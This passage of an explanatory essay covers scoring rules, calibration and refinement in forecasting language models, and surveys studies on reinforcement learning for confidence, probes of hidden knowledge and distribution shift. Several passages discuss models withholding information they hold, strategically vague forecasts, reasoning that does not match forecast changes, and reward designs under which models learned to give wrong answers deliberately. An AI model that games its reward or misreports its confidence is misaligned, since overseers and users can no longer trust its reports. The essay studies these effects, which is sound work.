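Even with unlimited data, a model may be unable to extract information that its input contains. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted coded messages. The messages contain the enemy's full plans, but an analyst who can't break the code learns almost nothing from them.

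*Predictive V-information* measures how much an input improves the best expected log score achievable by any model in V, the set of models the forecaster is able to use. It equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible model, but it can be much lower for a smaller V.

In the earlier example, the colours of two instruments match exactly when it rains. Together the instruments contain 0.693 nats of information about rain, but a model that only adds up a separate contribution from each can do no better than forecasting 50% every day, so its usable information is zero. If an earlier step computes whether the colours match, the same model can use all 0.693 nats.

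Computation can therefore create usable information, as Xu and colleagues emphasise, although it can't create information in the ordinary sense. This complicates the three ceilings on refinement, because the input ceiling assumes unlimited skill. A limited model may fall far below that ceiling while using all the information it can.

The network ceiling has the same problem, because it assumes that whoever reads the internal state has unlimited skill. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that an internal representation can contain a lot of information about an outcome in a form so tangled that little of it is usable. A network could hold the colours of both instruments internally and still answer 50% because its last layer only adds them up. A researcher with a better decoder could recover the forecast, and the network would seem to have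 withheld it.

### Features that networks stop learning

A network may also fail to use a feature despite having ample capacity to do so. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this *gradient starvation*. In its example, two features each identify a category perfectly, but one appears in every member of the category and the other in only some. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one, so the network isn't confident about a case that has only the rarer feature.

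Under the log score, each training case pushes the network's forecast (measured in log-odds) by an amount equal to the gap between forecast and outcome. If an event happened and the forecast was 50%, the push is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised the forecast to 99%, the push is only 0.01, so the training signal for other features is 50 times weaker.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with a network of 500 hidden units that sorts points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line separates the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly, so that a straight line just separates the classes, the network ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard regularisers didn't change this. The same network learned the curved boundary for the unshifted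 points, so limited capacity can't be the explanation.

The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that making the stronger feature stronger reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. It proposes penalising large log-odds, which keeps the stronger feature from making the forecast as extreme, and this restored the curved boundary. But the penalty also pulls every forecast toward 50%, so the true probability no longer minimises the expected total loss, and the forecasts may need recalibrating afterwards.

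In the example with the shifted points, neglecting the vertical coordinate doesn't reduce the refinement of the forecasts for the training cases, because the horizontal coordinate already determines the class of each one. The vertical coordinate matters only for cases where the horizontal one is missing or misleading.

The training signal is stronger when outcomes are uncertain. A network that has learned to use only the barometer never forecasts more than an 18% chance of a storm, but storms follow 60% of radar echoes. Its forecasts on echo days are therefore at least 42 percentage points too low on average, and training will keep adjusting the network to reduce this error by using the radar, if it has the capacity.

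The push to learn from radar can still disappear if a large network memorises which training days had storms, because the gaps between its forecasts and the outcomes then shrink on every training day whether or not it has learned anything about radar. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) draws on earlier research to make the related point that fitting the training data, learning the real signal and fitting the noise need not progress together. A near-perfect score on the training data is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned every useful feature, and scores on new cases are more informative.

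### When a limit looks like a strategy

The network drops a feature because of its effect on the score, its complexity or the order in which training finds it, not as a strategy to influence what users do with the forecasts. But the lost refinement can still happen to benefit the network's developer. Suppose the residents close their shutters whenever the chance of a storm is above 5%, and the developer earns a fee each time. With the radar feature, every forecast is at least 8.5%, so the residents close their shutters every day, whereas with the barometer feature they would do so on only half of the days. The developer therefore earns twice as much from the vaguer forecasts, even though the network was trained honestly on the Brier score.

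Suspicion would be more reasonable if the omissions changed with what the forecaster had at stake. Suppose residents changed their threshold from 5% to 30% while the score, training data and network stayed the same. A network limited only by capacity would keep merging the same days, while a strategic one would have a reason to merge different days. Limited capacity should also matter less in a larger network, but a strategic forecaster could use the extra capacity to choose more precisely which days to merge.

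The developer may be strategic even if the network isn't. The developer can get the more profitable forecasts by choosing the Brier score over the log score, while still training only with a strictly proper scoring rule.

Limited capacity also lets a forecaster serve an outside interest with less damage to its score. Suppose a town cancels its fair only when the forecast chance of a storm is at least 50%, and a ticket seller controls the forecasts. If the network uses the radar, hiding its warnings by forecasting 10% every day worsens the Brier score by 0.0077. Replacing the radar with the barometer hides the warnings just as well, since no forecast then exceeds 18%, and worsens the score by only 0.0013. With a weight of λ on the score, the ticket seller needs to gain just over 0.0013λ per forecast to benefit overall from the switch.

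## What happens when language models are trained on proper scores?

A language model can express a forecast in two places: in the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and in a number it writes, such as "80%". Developers apply strictly proper scores to both. *Next-word prediction* applies the log score to every word of a text. *Reinforcement learning* has the model write a forecast and then rewards it according to what happened. (The calculations in this section are original working unless the text credits them to a source.)

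### Predicting words and predicting events

Suppose a newspaper prints the barometer reading, then a columnist's forecast, then the next day's weather. Depending on the reading, the chance of rain is 80% or 20%, but the columnist always writes "50%". A model trained on this newspaper gets its best log score by predicting "50%" with certainty for the columnist's forecast and giving "rain" a probability of 80% or 20% for the weather. Both predictions use everything the barometer shows. But a user who asks this model to write a forecast gets the columnist's 50%.

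Next-word training produces one kind of calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. In base models, which have had only next-word training, this confidence matched how often the answer was right. They argue that a mismatch would leave an easy way to improve the log score. If an answer gets 70% of the probability in cases where it is right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability to other answers improves the score.

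The match broke down in models trained further to follow instructions, and in base models that reasoned step by step before answering. Even where it holds, it shows only that the model's answers are calibrated, and a model that merges cases can be calibrated too. The match also concerns how often the model gives an answer, and the confidence it states in words may be quite different.

### Scoring forecasts against events

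To train stated forecasts directly, developers need events whose outcomes they know and the model doesn't. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B news from before a cutoff date and asked it about events after that date. A separate model looked up the outcomes. The theorem about strictly proper scores requires that forecasts not influence the outcomes, and these forecasts couldn't because the events were already over.

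The model wrote four forecasts for each question. Training then made forecasts that beat the group's average score more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance of rain, and the model sometimes writes 80% and sometimes 50%. Under the Brier score, 80% does better by 0.21 if it rains and worse by 0.39 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is the same 0.09 as before, so training favours the refined forecast on average, although one update in five favours the 50% forecast instead.

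This method compares only forecasts that the model writes. If all of its forecasts for a question are 50%, they get the same score, and training on that question doesn't push the model toward a different forecast. A model that is vague in every sample can therefore stay vague under a strictly proper score, unless training on other questions changes its answers to this one.

Turtel and colleagues trained a language model on 5,120 questions using the log score. On 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, barely better than saying 50% every time, to 0.179. A model seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. Training also reduced the smaller model's *calibration error*, the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happened, from 0.22 to 0.10. The researchers didn't report how well the forecasts separated events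 that happened from those that didn't, so better calibration may explain much of the improvement in Brier score.

Other developers have had similar results. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 110,000 events. When seven of its forecasts were combined for each question, its Brier score was 0.193, about as good as that of OpenAI's o1, and it was better calibrated. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that training on about 10,000 questions moved OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B from far behind the leading models to marginally ahead of those in its comparison. But *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards like the Brier score makes calibration worse in practice, and proposes removing noise from the outcomes used in training.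 A strictly proper score determines which forecast is best on average, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular training method will find that forecast.

### Five strictly proper rewards

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on refinement in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately on each of five strictly proper scores. Every training run used the same 7,076 questions about news events, with eight forecasts per question and 200 training steps. They tested each version on 965 other questions, taking five forecasts for each.

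Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to the imaginary users who act at low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) to those who act at thresholds near 50%.

To measure how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, they used *AUC*, the chance that a random event that happened got a higher forecast than a random one that didn't, counting ties as half. AUC is 0.5 if every forecast is the same and 1 if the separation is perfect. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so shifting them all up or down by the same amount to improve calibration doesn't change it.

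They also estimated why each version's Brier score improved, using a statistical model that separates *bias* (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), *information* (variation that tracks the outcomes) and *noise* (variation that doesn't). The last column below shows information's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Information gain |
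|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a forecaster that said 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204 under the Brier rule. The untrained model beat this by 0.018 and the Brier-trained version by 0.039. More than half of the estimated improvement from training came from reducing bias, which doesn't require getting better at telling which events will happen. Training also made the forecasts modestly more informative. The 3.7% improvement from information lowered the score by about 0.007, roughly what a forecaster loses by reporting 50% for events it could have separated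 into 42% and 58%.

The differences between the rewards are less certain. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs with three random seeds each, and the average AUC was 0.7395 for both. They estimated that the Brier-trained versions still had more information but also more noise and bias, which would explain why they were no better at ranking events.

Because of this noise, a single forecast also leaves out some of what the model could report. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of the Brier-trained version's five forecasts for each question, AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.771 and the Brier score improved from 0.165 to 0.161, even though the model and the news articles were the same. Random variation between forecasts is enough to explain this, without assuming that the model had a motive to withhold information.

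The experiment used one model and one set of questions, and three of the five rewards had only one training run. All five used the same training settings, which may have suited some rewards better than others. Average response length also ranged from 363 tokens (words or parts of words) with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so some of the differences between the versions may come from how much reasoning each one wrote.

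We also can't tell from the results how far any version was from maximal refinement. Each event happens only once, so nobody can observe what probability the articles supported. A Brier score of 0.165 could reflect either very uncertain events or merged cases.

### When the model also chooses the answer

In many experiments, the model answers a question and then states its confidence that the answer is right. It can therefore improve its score by changing its answer, which a forecaster of fixed events can't do. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If it gives that answer with 60% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.24. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, it gets a perfect score of 0. That forecast is honest and as refined as possible for the answer given, but the user doesn't get the model's best answer.

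Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by giving one point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

if it reports p honestly. This increases with p, so the model does best to give its best answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that the Brier score can count for at most as much as the point for a correct answer. At three times that weight, the model in the example expects 0.6 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12 from its best answer and does better with a deliberate mistake. The log score has the same problem when combined with one point for a correct answer. Tan and colleagues also found models learning to answer some questions wrongly on practical datasets when the reward allowed it.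 *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) takes another approach and uses the log score to train only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B with questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with the usual reward for reasoning models, which depends only on whether the answer is correct.

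| Source of confidence | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Correctness-only model, probability of the answer's words | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Model also trained on the Brier score, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Both models answered about 62–63% of the questions correctly. The stated confidence of the model trained only on correctness was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The probabilities it gave to the words of its answers separated them fairly well, so the model had information about its mistakes that its stated confidence left out. Training on the Brier score produced a stated confidence that was almost as informative as those probabilities and far better calibrated.

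### What probes find inside models

Researchers look for unreported information by training *probes*, small classifiers that use a network's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. If a probe predicts this better than the network's stated confidence does, the internal activity contains information that the stated confidence leaves out.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to factual questions, such as who wrote a book. It pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. It calculates this share first from the model's word probabilities (including the probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct) and then from a probe. The model has *hidden knowledge* if the probe ranks the answers better.

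The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe's measure was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model never gave the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. For example, when asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave a 76% probability to BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. It never answered "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

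These models were trained to predict the next word and follow instructions, and they were tested on facts instead of forecasts. The results therefore show that ordinary training can leave a lot of information unused, but not how much would still be unused after training on a strictly proper score.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developer had trained to forecast by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model's prompt also includes an explanation of the Brier score and an instruction to maximise its reward. The model outputs a predicted outcome and its confidence in that prediction.

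For this forecaster, the probe and the stated confidence were about equally good at ranking, each with an AUC of about 0.76. The probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 compared with 0.093, because the model was overconfident. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Anyone with a record of its past forecasts could correct this overconfidence without examining its internals. The probe and the stated confidence might still contain different information, so combining them might be more useful than using either alone.

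In two models without this forecasting training, the probe also ranked answers better.

| Model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Some responses revealed the answer or its probability in the reasoning that the probe read. After removing these, the probe's advantage was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which could be due to chance, and 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, which was statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if forecasting training makes a model's stated number reflect more of its internal information. But the models also differ in size and design, so a stronger test would probe the same model before and after training.

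Sarfati and colleagues also checked the reasoning the forecaster writes with its forecast. In 460 cases, removing one news article changed the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between attempts. Scoring only the forecast does nothing to prevent this mismatch.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in two reasoning models. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time, and its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.455, much worse than the 0.196 it would have got by saying 27% every time. A probe scored 0.097. The probe also had a higher AUC (0.91 compared with 0.81), so recalibrating the stated confidence would not have closed the gap.

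They then replaced the confidence stated in the model's sampled answers with the probe's scores and trained a base version of the model on the result. On the three question sets not used in training, the calibration error of the stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. So a model of this kind can learn to state much of the information the probe detects. But the probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUC was only about 0.65. Gekhman and colleagues' probe may have found more because they trained it specifically to compare answers to the same question.

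*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports an even larger gap between internal and stated confidence. As the images were degraded, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%, even in a condition where it was right only 22% of the time. But its internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.99.

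Probes can both understate and overstate what a model could report. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a simple probe on the correctness-only model had an AUC of 0.55, while the same model's word probabilities had an AUC of 0.72, so a weak probe doesn't show that the information is missing. But a probe is also trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, and it may pick up patterns, such as which topics are difficult, that the model never uses to judge its answers.

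Rewarding only correct answers doesn't train a model to connect its stated confidence with its internal state. It is therefore unsurprising if a probe of that state gives a different probability from the one the model states, even if the model gains nothing from being vague. A strategic forecaster could show the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't reveal a motive.

### Measuring what one confidence level hides

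Another approach is to look for different success rates among answers with the same stated confidence. Suppose a model gives many answers 80% confidence and is right on 80% of them overall, but on 90% of one half and 70% of the other. Its grouping loss, Tasche's name for the score loss from giving the same confidence to answers with different success rates, is then at least 0.1² = 0.01. The true loss could be larger, because dividing the answers more finely might reveal more differences.

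*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) presents a method for estimating this loss and finds it in modern image and text classifiers. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to language models. The researchers asked Mistral-7B for people's birth years and measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were. The model's confidence looked well calibrated overall and for American and French people, but it was badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

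Chen and colleagues also used decision trees to split questions by the model's internal representation of them, looking for groups with different success rates. They found a grouping loss of at least 0.048 (converted to the Brier scale used here) in Mistral-7B's stated confidence in its answers about who composed a piece of music. That is about half the loss from merging 80% and 20%. The model's loss from miscalibration was roughly ten times as large, at 0.47. On questions about birth years and company founders, they detected a grouping loss of at most 0.004.

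The measured loss depends on where researchers look for the differences. Groups found in a model's internal representation show information the network had. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using a stronger model's probabilities as a reference instead. A stronger model may extract more from the input, so the loss measured this way also includes the weaker model's lack of skill.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time, but makes all its mistakes by confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score of 0.16 is all grouping loss, because anyone who could recognise the questions that cause this confusion could predict every mistake. The model may never have learned what these questions have in common, or its internal state may distinguish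 them while its stated confidence doesn't. A probe could help tell these cases apart, but finding the distinction inside the model wouldn't show whether training had failed to connect it to the stated confidence or the model had an incentive to leave it out.

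## Does refinement learned in training survive a change of conditions?

An expected score is an average over the cases a forecaster meets in training. Training on it therefore has a strong effect on forecasts for common cases, a weak effect on forecasts for rare ones, and no direct effect on forecasts for cases that never occur. Suppose a hurricane warning reaches the rainy town on one day in 10,000, and rain always follows. A forecaster that says 50% on those days adds 0.25 to its Brier score each time, but this worsens its average by only 0.000025. If no warning ever arrives during training, the same habit costs nothing. The uniqueness theorem of Holzmann and Eulert has this limit too. It fixes the best-scoring forecast in almost every case, and "almost every" leaves out anything that has zero probability under the training conditions. (The calculations in this section are original working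 unless the text credits them to a source.)

### A new mix of familiar cases

In the mildest change, which machine learning researchers call *covariate shift*, some kinds of case become more common, but the same evidence still implies the same probability of the outcome. Suppose a wet season in the town raises the share of days with an 80% chance of rain from half to three quarters. An ideal forecaster, one that reports the true probability given all its information, doesn't need to change anything. Its forecasts of 80% and 20% are still calibrated and as refined as possible.

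A limited forecaster, by contrast, loses calibration when the mix of days changes. A network that can't read the barometer forecasts 50% every day, which was calibrated when the two kinds of day were equally common. In the wet season it rains on ¾ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.2 = 65% of days, so the forecast is 15 percentage points too low. Any forecast that merges different cases is an average weighted by the training mix, so it becomes inaccurate when that mix changes. The same is true of a forecaster that merges cases on purpose, unless it adjusts its averages to the new mix.

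The new mix can also make a network's choice of features a poor one. In the storm example, the network that minimised the Brier score kept the radar because, with echoes on 3% of days, the radar was worth 0.0077 and the barometer 0.0064. If echoes appear on 1% of days and mean the same as before, the radar is worth 0.0026, and the barometer would probably have been the better feature to keep.

In most tests of trained forecasters, the share of events that happen is close to the share in training. When Turtel and colleagues compared five scores, 27.0% of the training events and 28.5% of the test events happened. They warn that their results may depend on this base rate, especially for the Beta(2,8) score, which puts most of its weight on low probabilities.

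### New rules

The relationship between the evidence and the outcome can also change while the evidence looks the same, which researchers call *concept shift*. If someone rewires the town's barometer to reverse its readings, the 80/20 forecaster will say 80% on the drier days and 20% on the wetter ones. It was ideal before the rewiring, and greater capacity wouldn't help it now unless something in its information reveals the change. A limited forecaster could do better or worse than the ideal one, depending on whether it relied on the barometer.

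Like the earlier forecaster with its numbers backwards, the 80/20 forecaster has now lost calibration but not refinement, so relabelling its forecasts would repair them. Relabelling can also repair real forecasts. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had language models forecast whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. A DeepSeek model answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score of 0.223 was worse than the 0.193 from always giving the base rate. Fitting a smooth curve from its stated probabilities to the outcomes improved the score to 0.148, so the original forecasts already contained useful information.

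Relabelling a forecaster's probabilities can't help if the evidence it relies on no longer predicts the outcome. This can happen even to a forecaster that was maximally refined in training and had good alternative evidence available.

### Two signals that always agree

Suppose two instruments, A and B, always agree in training. Half the time both indicate a 90% chance of rain, and half the time both indicate 10%. A model that uses only A forecasts 90% or 10% and has a Brier score of 0.09. It is maximally refined, because using B as well would never change its forecast.

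Then A breaks and gives random readings, while B keeps working. The model still forecasts 90% on half the days and 10% on the other half, but it now rains on half the days in each group. The forecast is off by 0.9 half the time and by 0.1 the other half, so the average score is ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. Of this, 0.4² = 0.16 is miscalibration, which relabelling both forecasts as 50% would remove. The remaining 0.25 is what a forecaster with no information would score by always forecasting 50%.

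| Forecaster | Brier score in training | Brier score after A breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only A | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Reads only A, relabelled after the break | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Reads only B | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reads both, says 50% if they disagree | 0.09 | 0.17 |

All of these forecasters tie in training under any strictly proper score, because B is conditionally independent of the rain given A, which meets the equality condition in Holzmann and Eulert's theorem. That independence holds in training but fails as soon as A breaks. More data of the same kind wouldn't break the tie. Which forecaster training produces depends on factors such as which signal is simpler to use or which one the network learns first.

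A few failures of A during training would break the tie, but B would score only slightly better. If A gives random readings on 1% of training days, a model that reads only A loses about 0.003 compared with one that reads B. That is about a hundredth of the 0.32 it will lose if A fails permanently.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they used a language model to write forecasting questions from news articles. More than 40% of the questions that had passed the first checks still contained their own answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 30,000 questions without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting, possibly because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. A leaked answer makes the other evidence redundant, much as A makes B redundant, but it is missing when the model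 forecasts a real event. After they removed the leaks, training improved the model. For their final version, they also included a random number of news excerpts, from zero to five, in each training prompt so that the model would cope with different amounts of news.

### Cases unlike any in training

When a case is unlike anything in training, the score doesn't determine one right forecast. Many forecasters can give the same ideal forecasts on every training case and still disagree about the new one. A sensible forecast then depends on assumptions that training didn't test, such as how much the new case resembles the old ones.

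A limited forecaster has to treat the new case as an old one. The storm network with room only for the radar feature can output only 60% or 8.5%. If a flock of birds shows up on the radar for the first time, the network forecasts a 60% chance of a storm and can't represent that the echo looks odd.

### When a vaguer forecast is the right one

The last forecaster in the table handles an unfamiliar case more sensibly. A and B never disagreed in training, so when they first disagree, one of them has presumably failed. If the forecaster has no idea which, the chance of rain given everything it knows is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 50%. By its own beliefs, saying 50% has an expected Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.41 for trusting one of the instruments. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that B is the working instrument, it should say 74% when B indicates rain and 26% when B indicates a dry day.

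This kind of vagueness is compatible with maximal refinement, because the forecaster isn't merging cases that it knows to be different. By the forecaster's own estimate, justified vagueness improves its expected score, while strategic coarsening worsens it. An honest forecaster that learns A is the broken instrument goes back to saying 90% or 10%, which distinguishes it from one that keeps saying 50% because it rents out umbrellas. The second forecaster worsens its expected score by 0.16 per forecast on days when the instruments disagree.

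A forecaster can also become vaguer without moving toward 50%. Turtel and colleagues prompt their model to "widen uncertainty" if its news is missing or insufficient. The events in their test set happened 28.5% of the time, so a model with no other information would do best to forecast 28.5% rather than 50%.

Training on a strictly proper score rewards caution on training questions with little evidence, because confident guesses on them score badly on average. But this caution may not generalise to new conditions. For example, a forecaster can learn to be cautious when articles are missing without learning to be cautious about articles full of false rumours, if its training included none.

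### New subjects

The most direct evidence comes from models trained on one subject and tested on others. Damani and colleagues used their combined reward for correctness and calibration to train one model on the factual questions described earlier and another on mathematics. They tested the first on six other question sets and the second on five. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones. Each cell below gives the result on the training subject, then on the new ones.

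| Study and training subject | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, factual questions | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.21 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.67 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.28 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 0.82 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.31 | 0.14 → 0.31 |

Calibration got much worse in all three cases. The first model still ranked its answers about as well as before, while the two mathematics models lost some of that ability. The first model's Brier score stayed the same despite its worse calibration because the score also depends on how uncertain the outcomes are, which differs between question sets. On the new subjects, Wang and colleagues' model was right 44% of the time. If it had stated 44% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.246, better than the 0.31 it got.

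Training on the Brier score still helped. On the same six new question sets, the model that Damani and colleagues trained only on correctness had an AUC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.46.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the confidence levels that models output before this training starts. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence level in proportion to how often the model uses it, so it barely adjusts low levels that the model rarely uses. The trained model was 39% less accurate on one mathematics benchmark than on another, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

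Their remedy is to show the model examples from the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning. They have it answer each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and either 1, if the answer was right, or 0, if it was wrong. They then use equal numbers of examples for each target. After this preparation and the same reinforcement learning, the calibration error on new subjects was 0.18 instead of 0.31, and the Brier score was 0.23. AUC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. So they mostly recovered calibration, and the model got only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

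A fall in AUC on a new subject doesn't by itself show a loss of refinement, because mistakes there may be harder to foresee. A probe of the network's internal state can help distinguish the two. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a related method, then trained a probe on ordinary mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems. The probe had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for the best of the other measures they tried, which included the model's stated confidence. The internal state therefore still held some information about the model's mistakes that the other measures did not capture.

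Other studies also find that calibration carries over only in part. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to state a confidence both before and after reasoning. It reports better calibration on science questions and trivia as well, but concludes that new subjects remain challenging. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one version of the method learns how a model's word probabilities relate to the agreement between its answers. It was well calibrated under familiar conditions, but did worse than the raw word probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. This looks like concept shift, since the relationship it had learned seems to differ between datasets.

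Even a change in question format can reduce the benefit of training. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Its score on open-ended questions rose from −0.009 to 0.086, on their version of the Brier score, where higher is better and zero confidence scores 0. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions instead raised it only to 0.004. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus.

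### Later dates and longer horizons

Forecasters face a change of conditions simply because time passes. Chandak and colleagues trained their final model on events up to April 2025 and tested it on 302 questions about events from May to August, taken from five news outlets that they hadn't used in training. Its accuracy and Brier score gradually worsened from month to month. But the untrained models got worse too, so the forecasting training probably didn't cause the decline. The trained model also had a better Brier score than the untrained models in every month, though each month had only 47 to 94 questions.

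Sarfati and colleagues found a sharper drop in a forecaster trained on the same question collection. Its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.76 on the usual test questions, but only 0.59 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting in late 2025 and early 2026. Its calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.18. Some of the decline could be due to missing evidence, because one of the two Al Jazeera sets came without news articles, and a model with less evidence should separate cases less well. On the usual questions, the forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the articles mentioned the answer, and at most 33% of the time when they didn't.

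The probe of the forecaster's internal state also became less well calibrated on the Al Jazeera questions, with its calibration error rising from 0.04 to 0.14. It was still better calibrated than the stated confidence, but no longer accurate enough to use without adjustment. A probe is fitted to its own training cases, so a change of conditions can make it less accurate, just as it can the model.

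More evidence doesn't always help a limited forecaster under new conditions, although it can never hurt an ideal one. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) tested several families of language models on events that happened after their training data ended. Adding news articles improved forecasts in some subject areas and worsened them in others, where the models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest reports. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), six models without internet access forecast prediction-market questions that resolved after their training cutoffs. The strongest barely beat a forecaster that always gives the base rate, and scores varied more by kind of event than by model size. The experiment doesn't separate events by how long after the cutoff they happened, so it can't show how quickly forecasts deteriorate.

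Longer horizons seem to call for more caution than models show by default. *LEAP* (2026) compares forecasts that a model gives in one step with forecasts made by eliciting likelihoods from the model and combining them. The combined forecasts spread probability more widely than the one-step forecasts, which tend to put most of it on a single outcome. On all four measures the researchers used, the combined forecasts' advantage grew with the time between the evidence and the outcome. This fits the idea that vaguer forecasts are often justified further ahead, but the method also changes how the model weighs evidence, which could explain some of the advantage.

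*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds the same kind of overconfidence in models that forecast numerical series, such as electricity demand. To forecast far ahead, many of these models predict a short stretch, add the prediction to their input and repeat. All the models that work this way were consistently overconfident in long-term forecasts, but less so when they predicted longer stretches at a time. One possible reason is that a model treats its earlier predictions as real observations, though it may never have been trained with predictions as input.

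## Would a model scored in training become vague once its forecasts are no longer scored?

Developers usually score a forecaster while they train it and may stop once they release it. Suppose the rainy town trains a model on old barometer readings under the Brier score until it forecasts 80% or 20%, then lends it to the shop that rents out umbrellas. If the model began to say 50% every morning, its average score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.25, but nobody would be calculating it. (The calculations in this section are original working unless the text credits them to a source.)

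### What training may have produced

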